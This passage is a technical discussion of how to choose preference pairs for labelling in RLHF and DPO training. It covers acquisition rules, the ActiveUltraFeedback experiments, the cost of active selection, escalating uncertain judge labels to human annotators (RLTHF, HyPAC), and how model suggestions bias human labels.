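The widest-interval rule has a weakness too. Suppose a fourth pair has a predicted lead of 3.0 ± 2.0. Measured in reward, its interval is the widest of all, but it lies entirely above zero, so there is little doubt about the winner. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore propose picking the pair with the highest value of

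half-width of the interval − size of the predicted lead.

The four pairs score 0.1, 1.4, −2.5 and −1.0, so this rule picks the second. InfoMax would also rank the second above the fourth, because the sigmoid compresses large leads.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than one based only on width. In their example, there are d unrelated comparisons, and the true lead is 1 in all but one of them, where it is a small number ε. The width-only rule needs labels in proportion to d/ε², while theirs needs them in proportion to d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a smallest lead of 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the proof assumes that the goal is to name the winner of every pair and that no pair is exactly tied. On pairs like the two jokes, the rule could use many labels to find a winner that hardly matters.

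### Earlier methods

Researchers already disagreed in early 2024 about which pairs to choose. Muldrew and colleagues picked the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward between the two responses. They used DPO's implicit reward, which is proportional to the change in a response's log-probability since training began. They hoped to find pairs on which the model was confident and wrong, because DPO makes larger updates on those. With a predicted gap of three points, the update has a weight of 0.95 if the model ranks the pair incorrectly and 0.05 if it ranks it correctly. But a pair with no predicted gap has a weight of 0.5, so the large-gap pairs would have a higher average weight only if the model were wrong about more than half of them. The method's gains probably come partly from the clearer contrast between the responses.

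Those gains were modest. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and graded the results, and the models had fewer than a billion parameters. On film reviews, the trained model beat the original 82% of the time after 256 labels, compared with 76% for random selection, but the lead shrank to 90% against 88% after 768 labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the trained model beat summaries written by people 60% of the time after 512 labels, compared with 56% for random selection. Entropy alone did about as well as random selection. When only the first 128 labels had been used, the rule and random selection did about equally well. This is what one would expect from the formula, because the implicit reward is zero for every response before training, so there are no differences in reward by which to rank the pairs.

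*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) takes the opposite view and treats a predicted chance near 0 or 1 as a sign that the model can already predict the answer correctly. *CoAct* (2026) confuses the two ideas. It tests a "preference certainty" rule that it credits to Muldrew and colleagues, but it picks the pairs with the lowest certainty, whereas their rule picked the highest. Because the same name can refer to different rules, comparing results in this field requires checking the formula as well.

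### ActiveUltraFeedback

The most thorough comparison of these rules comes from Melikidze and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and processed them in batches of 64. Each batch goes through five steps:

1. Thirty openly available models from 12 families answer each prompt. They range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and each receives a random instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest.
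2. The ensemble predicts a reward, with upper and lower bounds, for every response.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. An annotator decides which of the two is better.
5. The heads of the ensemble learn from the new label along with earlier ones.

The annotator was a language model, Qwen3-235B. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this kind of scoring matched human judgements 62.7% of the time. Qwen3-235B also wrote one of the 30 responses to each prompt, so a preference for its own responses may have affected some labels.

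The researchers compared nine ways of choosing a pair. Random picks any two responses. The UltraFeedback method scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others, while MaxMin scores all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs the responses of a large and a small Qwen3 model and assumes the large model's is better, so it needs no labels. DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best of many options, and usually compare two strong responses. The other three are InfoMax, DeltaUCB and DRTS, a randomised relative of DeltaUCB. DRTS draws a random reward within each response's bounds and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest.

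For each method, the researchers trained a copy of Tulu 3 8B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, with DPO and gave it four tests: maths (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval), avoiding falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and a judge model's comparison of its responses (AlpacaEval 2). They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model, which averaged 50.6 on the four tests and scored 29.0 on RewardBench 2.

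| Method | Responses scored per prompt | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | – | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Random | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback method | 4 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
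| DeltaQwen | 0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The methods that look for a wide quality gap worked far better than the others for training the language model. In the pairs DRTS chose, the annotator scored the winner 4.75 on average and the loser 1.97. For DTS, the scores were 4.86 and 4.58, which left little for DPO to learn from. InfoMax often chose responses from small, older models because their quality varied unpredictably. Learning to tell these models' good responses from their bad ones may help a reward model. InfoMax beat Random on RewardBench 2, but only by 1.9 points, just under the two points that the researchers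 treat as significant.

DeltaQwen had the best average on the four tests without using any labels. For this purpose, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pairing a good response with a bad one, and little from asking an annotator which is better. But DeltaQwen was much worse than Random for training a reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its narrow choice of models.

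The main claim, which applies to DPO, is that active selection gives equal or better results with one-sixth of the data. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen by Random, the UltraFeedback method or the older active rules. A reward model, however, needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of only a third.

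The evidence for reward models is even weaker. Over five runs each, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained an average of 27.7 and 28.2 points on RewardBench 2, about the same as Random's 27.8 from a single run. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect luck and tuning. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for the ensemble and kept those that did best on the benchmarks, whereas Random has no ensemble to tune. The repeated runs may also have used settings that suited DPO better than reward modelling. On three other sets of prompts, DeltaUCB beat Random on all three and DRTS on two. The advantage in DPO is much better supported, since the repeated runs averaged gains of 11.4 and 10.1 points, over twice Random's 4.6, and both rules also beat Random on the other three sets of prompts.

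That advantage shrank when the researchers replaced DPO with SimPO, another way of training directly on preference pairs. On the full dataset, Random gained 16.6 points, DeltaUCB 17.5 and DRTS 18.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between SimPO runs. Random selection with SimPO did better than any selection rule with DPO. A team that already has 60,000 labels might gain more from changing its training method than from improving its selection rule, although Random needed most of those labels to catch up.

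The rules also depend on having bad responses to choose from. DRTS gained 11.2 points in a separate run with all 30 models in the pool. It gained 1.7 with only the 15 largest, 7.3 with the 15 smallest, and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. The running example is closest to the pool of large models, because the deployed model and its successor are probably similar in quality. DeltaUCB would find few pairs with a wide gap in quality there, unless the team added responses from a weaker model.

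### When random choice does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' method that picks high-entropy prompts and then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, generating new responses from the current model as training went on. Reward models and models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family supplied the labels. When they used GPT-5-mini's labels to train three of the models to avoid harmful answers, random selection produced a higher win rate against the starting model than active selection for all three, by between 3 and 19 percentage points. With a strong reward model as the annotator, random selection was ahead by 4 points in one case and within a point of active selection in the other two.

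Active selection did offer some protection against failed training runs. In three combinations of model and weaker reward model, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 to 12 points, while active selection changed it by less than one. There were only three runs of each, and the results varied so much that one or two failed runs probably account for most of the difference. In one such failure, a small model gave empty responses to all 16 test prompts after training, yet the reward model still scored it above the original more than 70% of the time. Improving the reward model seems a more direct remedy than improving the acquisition rule.

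Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection added little because modern models need only light steering and their own responses already make good training data, but they did not test this explanation. The source of the candidates may also matter. They all came from the model in training, which would leave few wide quality gaps, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback could draw on 30 models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection rule, so their result doesn't rule out that others would help.

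A diverse pool can also help random selection. Two responses drawn at random from 30 very different models often differ in quality and style, so a reward model is trained on varied comparisons even when the pairs aren't deliberately chosen. Melikidze and colleagues explain Random's good results on RewardBench 2 this way.

Choosing pairs at random also makes sense when the initial reward model is weak. A rule that ranks pairs by poor predictions is close to random anyway, and may be worse than random if the errors follow a pattern. Muldrew and colleagues' first round is an example of the harmless case, where selection was close to random. ActiveUltraFeedback avoided the problem by building its ensemble on a Skywork reward model already trained on a large amount of preference data. A team without such a model should probably choose its first few hundred pairs at random.

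These experiments don't isolate the effects of noisy labels or outliers, but either could cancel the benefit of choosing pairs. Rules that favour uncertain pairs give annotators the hardest comparisons. If an annotator matches the majority view on 84% of ordinary pairs, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT, but on only 60% of hard ones, a majority vote of five annotators would be right on 68% of the hard pairs, less often than one annotator on an ordinary pair.

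Outliers are items unlike the rest of the pool, such as garbled prompts or responses that break off halfway. The ensemble was trained on few of them, so it tends to be uncertain about them. If 100 of the team's 10,000 pairs are broken in this way and have the widest intervals, a fifth of its labels will go to broken pairs when it labels the 500 most uncertain. A random sample of 500 would contain about five.

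But the outlier is sometimes the most important item. Das and colleagues prove this using an artificial case in which all the prompts but one give the reward model the same information. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the odd prompt goes unlabelled and the model picks the wrong response to it. Their measure counts only the worst prompt, so random selection scores badly even though the model is right on the other 9,999. Most teams would accept that result for a prompt about poetry but not for one about an overdose. Das and colleagues also report that their method did better than random selection in experiments with two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B.

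A rule that looks for unusual pairs will find both the overdose and the garbled text. Annotators can spot garbled text in seconds, so the team should let them skip it. It would also be sensible to choose part of each batch at random, which limits the damage if the rule turns out to be a bad one. (The team still needs a separate random sample for measurement.)

### What selection costs

Active selection requires a team to generate and score candidate responses, then discard most of them. Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 GPU hours to generate 1.8 million responses and 32 for the ensemble and selection. They used another 600 to score every response with the annotator model. This made the experiments easier to run, but a team using one of the two-response rules would not need to do it.

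Whether active selection is worthwhile depends mainly on who supplies the labels. Choosing 10,000 pairs, each from 30 responses, means generating 300,000 responses, which takes about 100 GPU hours at the same rate. Labelling 60,000 random pairs requires 120,000 responses, or about 40 hours. If the one-sixth claim holds, active selection saves 50,000 labels but uses about 60 more GPU hours, plus a few for the ensemble. Crowdworkers cost 93 cents per usable label in the pronoun task, and at that price the saved labels would cost nearly $47,000, far more than the GPU time. At a tenth of a cent each from GPT-5.2, they would cost $50, and selection would probably lose money. The financial case therefore depends on using human labels, but both ActiveUltraFeedback and Oh and colleagues' study used labels from models.

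Oh and colleagues also object to the time selection takes. Each cycle of choosing and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it. The extra three minutes is a serious delay when a model labels the pairs in moments, but it matters less when people do the labelling, because an annotator needs about that long for a few pairs.

Waiting for human labels causes a different delay. ActiveUltraFeedback updates its ensemble after every 64 prompts, so 10,000 labels would take over 150 rounds, and few teams could organise their annotators that way. With weekly batches, a selection rule has to choose hundreds or thousands of pairs before it receives any new labels, and it may choose many similar ones, such as 500 pairs about inheritance law. The experimental-design rule works better with large batches. The matrix H depends on the pairs already chosen and the current predictions,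 so the team can update it after choosing each pair, without waiting for its label. Once the batch contains enough pairs about inheritance law, the scores of similar pairs fall and the rule chooses pairs on other topics.

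## Deciding which labels to leave to the model

An acquisition rule picks the pairs a model would learn most from, and a team may leave the rest unlabelled. With escalation, the judge labels every pair, and people then relabel the pairs on which it is least reliable.

### What escalation can fix

The running example has so far assumed a judge that disagrees with people on 12% of pairs. Suppose instead that it is wrong on 20% of the 10,000 pairs, and on 45% of the 2,000 where it is least confident. It then gets 2,000 labels wrong, 900 of them among the least confident pairs and 1,100 among the other 8,000. If annotators who err 10% of the time relabel the 2,000 least confident pairs, they get 200 wrong instead of 900, and the total number of wrong labels falls to 1,300.

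Relabelling 2,000 random pairs would have replaced 400 wrong labels with 200, reducing the total number of errors only to 1,800. Escalating the other 8,000 pairs as well would remove only 300 more errors, because the judge is wrong on 13.75% of them, which is not much worse than the annotators. At the pronoun task's price of 93 cents a label, the first 2,000 escalated pairs cost about $2.70 for each error removed, and the next 8,000 would cost about $25.

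The escalated pairs are also likely to be the hardest for people, and if annotators err on 30% of them, the total falls only to 1,700.

For a single pair, let e be the chance that the judge is wrong, h the chance that an annotator is wrong, L the cost of a wrong label and c the price of a human one. Escalation is worthwhile when

(e − h) × L > c.

If the team would pay $5 to remove a wrong label, annotators err 10% of the time and a human label costs 93 cents, the team should send annotators the pairs on which the judge has more than about a 29% chance of being wrong. It can't observe that probability for a single pair, so it needs a proxy.

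### Signals that a label is unreliable

The simplest signal is the judge's stated confidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated their accuracy. Overconfidence alone would not matter much for escalation, which only requires wrong verdicts to have lower confidence than right ones. A judge that reported 99% on every correct verdict and 97% on every wrong one would be badly overconfident but ideal for this purpose. A worse problem is that the reported confidence often barely varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, though larger models may do better.

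Token probabilities are the probabilities that a model assigns to the pieces of text it generates. If a judge answers with a single letter, its probability for that letter measures its confidence and requires no extra computation, provided the model's supplier reveals it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a threshold chosen for one signal is no use for the other.

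*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on five benchmarks. In one set-up, a small Qwen model answered questions and passed the doubtful ones to an expert, with a limit of 5% on the overall error rate. Token probabilities saved more of the expert's work on four of the five benchmarks. On logic puzzles they saved 44% of the cost, while stated confidence saved 1%, even though the researchers averaged it over ten requests.

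Token probabilities can be misleading because, as *SCOPE* (2026) points out, a judge with a position bias can be highly confident and wrong. Showing each pair in both orders helps to expose this bias. If the judge gives response A a 95% chance when A comes first and 10% when it comes second, the average is 52.5%, and the pair should go to a person. Token probabilities are also less informative when the judge writes out an argument before its verdict. It has usually settled on an answer by the time it reaches the final letter, so that letter's probability is a poor measure of how close the decision was.

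A team can also run the judge several times and measure how often it reaches the same verdict, though this can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes such methods as well calibrated but expensive, and proposes estimating confidence from the model's internal activations in a single run, which requires access to those activations. Ten runs on each of 10,000 pairs cost $100 with a judge priced at a tenth of a cent per verdict, about the price of 108 human labels, and $1,200 at $12 per 1,000 verdicts, the price that *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives for GPT-6 with little reasoning.

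Using several different models gives a better chance of exposing such a mistake. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measured disagreement with normalised vote entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where n is the number of models, p is the share of them that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. If six models split three, two and one, D is 0.56. When there are only two possible labels, six models can't score above 0.39, so a threshold from one task may not suit another.

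Three models labelled 825 remarks by tutors that experts had already labelled, and their majority vote became less accurate as their disagreement rose. Models from different companies disagreed much more often than models from the same company, which makes them more useful for finding labels that people should check. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models make some of the same errors. In the earlier example of three judges with half their errors in common, 14% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

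These signals can also be combined. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict whether a language model's content-moderation decision was correct. Its inputs were token probabilities, stated confidence, and whether the language model had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. They measured the predictor's performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision ranks above a randomly chosen error, which is 0.5 for guessing. For GPT-4o mini's decisions on text, combining the signals raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.93. Results on videos were mixed, with AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite falling from 0.75 to 0.68. Training the text predictor took about 3,500 labelled examples, more than the whole budget in the running example.

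Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the moderation company Zefr, also report large savings. For GPT-4o mini on text, their predictor had an expected cost of $38, compared with $132 for the best simple threshold and $127 for accepting every decision. But their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then also subtracts that cost from the total. Their figures imply that the predictor caught about 100 of 150 errors with 148 reviews. Adding the cost of the reviews to the cost of the missed errors gives about $123 for the predictor and $219 for the threshold, so the predictor was much better than the threshold but barely better than accepting every decision. A review cost 64% as much as an error, so even with perfect reviewers, escalating a decision was worthwhile only if it had more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

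### RLTHF

Another signal is a conflict between a reward model's scores and the labels it was trained on. Training fits the scores to the labels, but if it stops early enough, the model learns the patterns that most of the labels share and can't fit every exception. A label that contradicts those patterns may be a mistake.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a labelling method on this idea. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", and most of the researchers work at Microsoft. The method has six steps:

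1. **Initial labels.** A general language model, such as GPT-4o, reads a description of the task and the criteria, then picks the better response in every pair.
2. **Reward model.** The team trains a reward model on those labels.
3. **Ranked curve.** For each pair, the software subtracts the reward of the rejected response from the reward of the chosen one. It sorts the pairs from the largest difference to the smallest, which produces a falling curve.
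4. **Elbow and knee.** The curve drops steeply at first, flattens out, then drops steeply again. The first bend is the elbow, and the labels to its left are mostly right. The second bend is the knee, and the labels to its right are the least accurate.
5. **Flipping and human labelling.** The reflection point is where the difference is as far below zero as the elbow is above it. Beyond that point, the software reverses the labels without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from the reflection point.
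6. **Iteration.** The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable machine labels, then draws a new curve for all the pairs.

Suppose the elbow is at a difference of 4 points and the knee is at 0.5. The reflection point is then at −4.

| Reward difference | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| Above 4 | RLTHF keeps it |
| 0.5 to 4 | RLTHF keeps it if it is far enough from the knee, and otherwise leaves it out of this round's training |
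| −4 to 0.5 | People replace it, starting near −4, until the round's budget runs out |
| Below −4 | RLTHF flips it |

Two settings control the training data for the next round. The back-off ratio sets how far from the knee a machine label must be to stay in the training data, and the amplification ratio sets how many times each human label appears (four by default). Starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without back-off and amplification, it reached 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% it reached with no human labels. A few thousand corrections had almost no effect when the training data still contained many uncorrected errors.

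Automatic flipping depends on the language model being right about the main patterns. If GPT-4o wrongly preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn to prefer them too, and might flip the few labels that correctly favoured a shorter one. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample of labels, less than 0.1% of the data, from the top of the first curve.

The main claim is that RLTHF matches full human annotation with 6% of the human labels on HH-RLHF and 7% on TL;DR, a set of comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The researchers ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the other three quarters. People therefore "labelled" about 24% to 28% of the pairs in the random quarter. Reward model accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR.

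Xu and colleagues also trained a small language model with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the DPO version's answers to those of the same model before DPO.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
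| All "human" labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

When the method called for a human label in this experiment, the software looked one up in the dataset instead of getting a new one from an annotator. Some of these labels were the reverse of what people had originally given. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that did not match the model's prediction. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments.

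The RLTHF paper flipped labels in both datasets because they contain many annotation mistakes. DPO had a higher win rate with the flipped labels than with the originals, at 55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% against 59.4% on TL;DR. But the flipping makes the test much easier. RLTHF uses a reward model to find suspicious labels, and the "human" labels it receives have already been made consistent by another reward model. Real annotators would make mistakes, especially on the hard pairs that RLTHF sends them, and amplification would repeat each mistake four times. The experiment therefore shows that RLTHF can recover a cleaned-up set of labels from a small part of it. It doesn't show that having real annotators label 6% of the data would match having them label all of it.

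The comparison with random selection is also weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues call the random baseline a strawman, and they don't mention using amplification or back-off with it. Since targeted labels were nearly useless without those two settings, much of RLTHF's advantage may come from how it used the labels rather than from which pairs it chose.

### What HyPAC guarantees

RLTHF sets its boundaries from the shape of a curve, with no promise about how many wrong labels will remain. HyPAC, the method from Zeng, Huang and colleagues, does make such a promise. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the guarantee is

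P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where R is the share of all labels that are wrong, ε is the limit the team sets, and α is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With both at 0.05, the team can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the labels are wrong.

HyPAC has three sources of labels: a fast model, a slower model that reasons at length, and people. Each item gets an uncertainty score. The fast model labels items below a first threshold, the slower model labels those between the first and a second, and people label the rest. To set the thresholds, the team draws a random calibration sample and has people label most of it. For each possible pair of thresholds, the software estimates the error rate from the sample and adds a margin for chance:

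upper bound = estimated error rate + 1.645 × s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the errors, m is the size of the sample, and 1.645 is the value for α = 0.05. It then chooses the cheapest thresholds whose upper bound is no more than ε.

The running example has only a judge and people, so it has one threshold. If people label a calibration sample of 300 pairs and the limit is 5%, the team can use a threshold only if it leaves nine or fewer wrong labels in the sample. Escalating the 2,000 least confident pairs would leave about 33 wrong labels, so the team would have to escalate far more pairs or accept a higher limit.

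Zeng, Huang and colleagues describe the guarantee as distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the data look like. It still needs several assumptions:

- The calibration sample and the items to be labelled must be independent draws from the same source. If a team sets its thresholds on the deployed model's responses and then applies them to those of a retrained successor, the guarantee lapses.
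- Human labels must be correct. If annotators err 10% of the time and label half the items, 5% of all the labels are wrong before the model has made a single mistake.
- The slower model must be at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty. Being more accurate on average isn't enough.
- The sample must be large enough for the normal approximation behind the margin. In the researchers' own tests this version of the bound sometimes let the error rate exceed the limit too often, and they offer alternatives that hold for small samples but save less.

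The guarantee also covers only the average. The overall error rate could be 5% while the rate on tax questions is 40%, if tax is a small part of the pool. And because R includes the labels that people supply, which count as perfect, the model's own labels can be worse than the limit suggests. If people label half the pool, a 5% limit allows a tenth of the model's labels to be wrong. A limit on the error rate among the judge's labels alone is more useful to a team that wants to know how far to trust them. *SCOPE* offers such a limit for pairwise judging, under the similar assumption that the calibration items and the new ones are interchangeable. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that such methods become unreliable when a judge picks the best of several responses, because higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement with people.

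HyPAC's best-known result is a 78.5% saving on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with an average error rate of 4.0%. The researchers used the benchmark's answers in place of expert labels and counted each one as 32,768 tokens, the longest output they allowed a model. The saving also excludes the calibration labels. They used 300 of the 500 problems for calibration and requested answers for about 270 of those, to save work on the other 200. Those labels would matter much less with 10,000 items. More importantly, the slower model already solved 96% of the problems, so its 4% error rate was within the limit without expert help. A judge that agrees with people on 68% of pairs, as GPT-5.2 did on the LMArena votes, would have to escalate a much larger share.

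### Correcting the instructions instead of the labels

Relabelling an item corrects only that label. If the judge made the mistake because its instructions were unclear, it will make the same mistake on similar items. He, Zhou and colleagues therefore used disagreement between models to decide which cases experts should discuss, and used the experts' answers to rewrite the judge's instructions.

The task was to classify what tutors say in mathematics lessons into 29 teaching moves, or none of them. Two education experts had written a codebook that defines each label and gives examples. Six models from different companies used an early version of it to label 6,595 remarks. The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts' time, and in each case GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook. The table shows how accurately the six models together labelled 4,032 other remarks with each version.

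| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | – | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about the ambiguities | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | About 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

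In the most successful version, each expert labelled 60 remarks on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' labels. Rewriting the codebook using the 120 labels and the reasons for them raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, whereas relabelling 120 of the 4,032 test remarks could have raised it by at most three. The new codebook can also be used on any number of further remarks.

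The experts had already spent six months on this material, so a team starting from nothing should not expect the same result from three hours' work. The study covered only one project and two experts, who also supplied the labels for the test. It didn't include a version in which experts explained randomly chosen cases, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones. Still, the advantage of correcting instructions over correcting labels is large enough that a team should try it before spending its budget on label corrections. In the running example, that might mean having specialists explain their choices on 100 escalated pairs, revising the judge's prompt, and running it again on all 10,000 before choosing which pairs to escalate.

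### Confident errors

In the running example, escalation leaves uncorrected the 1,100 errors that the judge made with confidence. These make up 85% of the 1,300 remaining errors, and they may do more harm in training than the same number of random mistakes. For example, if the judge is confidently wrong because it favours longer answers, the errors all push the successor towards longer answers.

On some tasks, a judge's confidence is little help in finding its errors. JEV, the judge described in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, accepts its own verdict when its confidence is high and passes the other cases to a stronger language model. On pairs matched for style, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting its errors. But on prose with no reference answer, every judge in the study had high confidence despite performing close to chance. Neither passing the doubtful cases to a stronger judge nor slightly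 lowering the confidence threshold would have helped much there.

The team therefore needs to draw its audit sample of 300 pairs at random from the 8,000 it left to the judge. If the human labels are correct, it would find about 41 errors, for an estimated error rate of 13.75%, plus or minus about 4 points. If the judge were wrong on only 5% of these pairs, as the team first assumed, the sample would contain about 15 errors, so the team could easily tell the two cases apart with an audit of this size.

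The figure of 41 depends on the audit labels being right. If annotators err 10% of the time, independently of the judge, they will disagree with it on about 63 of the 300 pairs, and the judge will look wrong on 21%. When there are only two possible labels and the team knows the annotators' error rate h, it can correct for this:

judge's error rate = (disagreement rate − h) / (1 − 2h).

With a disagreement rate of 21% and h at 10%, this gives 13.75% again, but the margin of error grows to nearly 6 points. Asking a specialist to settle the 63 disagreements is probably a better use of money, because it also shows which of the judge's labels were wrong. It would miss only about four pairs, those on which the judge and the annotator made the same mistake.

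Correcting the errors found in the audit removes only 41 of about 1,100, so the audit is more useful for locating the rest. Suppose 60 of the 300 audited pairs are about tax and contain 24 of the 41 errors. The judge would then be wrong on about 40% of tax pairs, however confident it is, and on about 7% of the others. The 8,000 pairs should include about 1,600 on tax, and relabelling those would remove about 480 errors. Relabelling the other 6,400 would make the data slightly worse, because the annotators make more errors on those pairs than the judge does.

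## Keeping human labels independent of the model's verdict

The audit in the running example relied on the assumption that the annotators' mistakes are independent of the judge's. That assumption fails if annotators can see the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge is wrong on 41 of the 300 audited pairs, and annotators who see its verdicts accept 40% of the wrong ones and overturn none of the right ones. They will find about 25 of the 41 errors, so the team will estimate the judge's error rate at 8% instead of nearly 14%. Labelling more pairs in the same way would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

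A human label can correct a judge model's verdict only if the annotator reached it independently. Annotators can lose that independence when they see the judge's verdict, hand the task to a chatbot, or follow instructions the judge drafted.

### What suggestions do to labels

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

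Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of suggestions on 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, workers marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or as answers already highlighted in the form.

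GPT-4's suggestions changed workers' labels a great deal and made the workers more confident, but no faster. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per quote, while those with suggestions took between 66 and 79, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
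| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines precision with the share of the correct labels that a model finds. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the people checking it. The suggestions could also have changed the conclusions of anyone studying the conversations. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotes, while workers with suggestions found it in 19.

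Asking several people doesn't make the labels independent of the model if they all see the same suggestion. Annotators most often agreed unanimously with GPT-4 when its answers were already highlighted, so a team that treats agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred those labels. *JABER* (2026) likewise notes that annotators who share an interface can share a bias.

This experiment can't show which set of labels was better. The unaided workers agreed with each other only weakly or moderately, and some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. Even if the assisted labels were better, they would be useless for testing GPT-4.

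*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found a different result on speed. Four policy experts assigned topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India, and their average pace rose from 96 words a minute unaided to 225 with GPT-4's suggestions. However, the average covers only three of the experts, one of whom sped up by 18% and another nearly fourfold, and each expert read different transcripts with and without help. The experts' labels also moved towards the model's, with kappa rising from 0.44 to 0.72. It's unclear whether suggestions save time, but they pulled labels towards the model's in both studies.

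### Chatbots and instructions drafted by the judge

An annotator who pastes the task into a chatbot has the same effect on the audit, and the team may never know. If 30% of the audit labels came from a chatbot that made all the same mistakes as the judge, the audit would find about 29 of the 41 errors. A chatbot from a different company than the judge's would only partly reduce this problem. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 70B against GPT-4's labels instead of unaided human ones, its F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.62.

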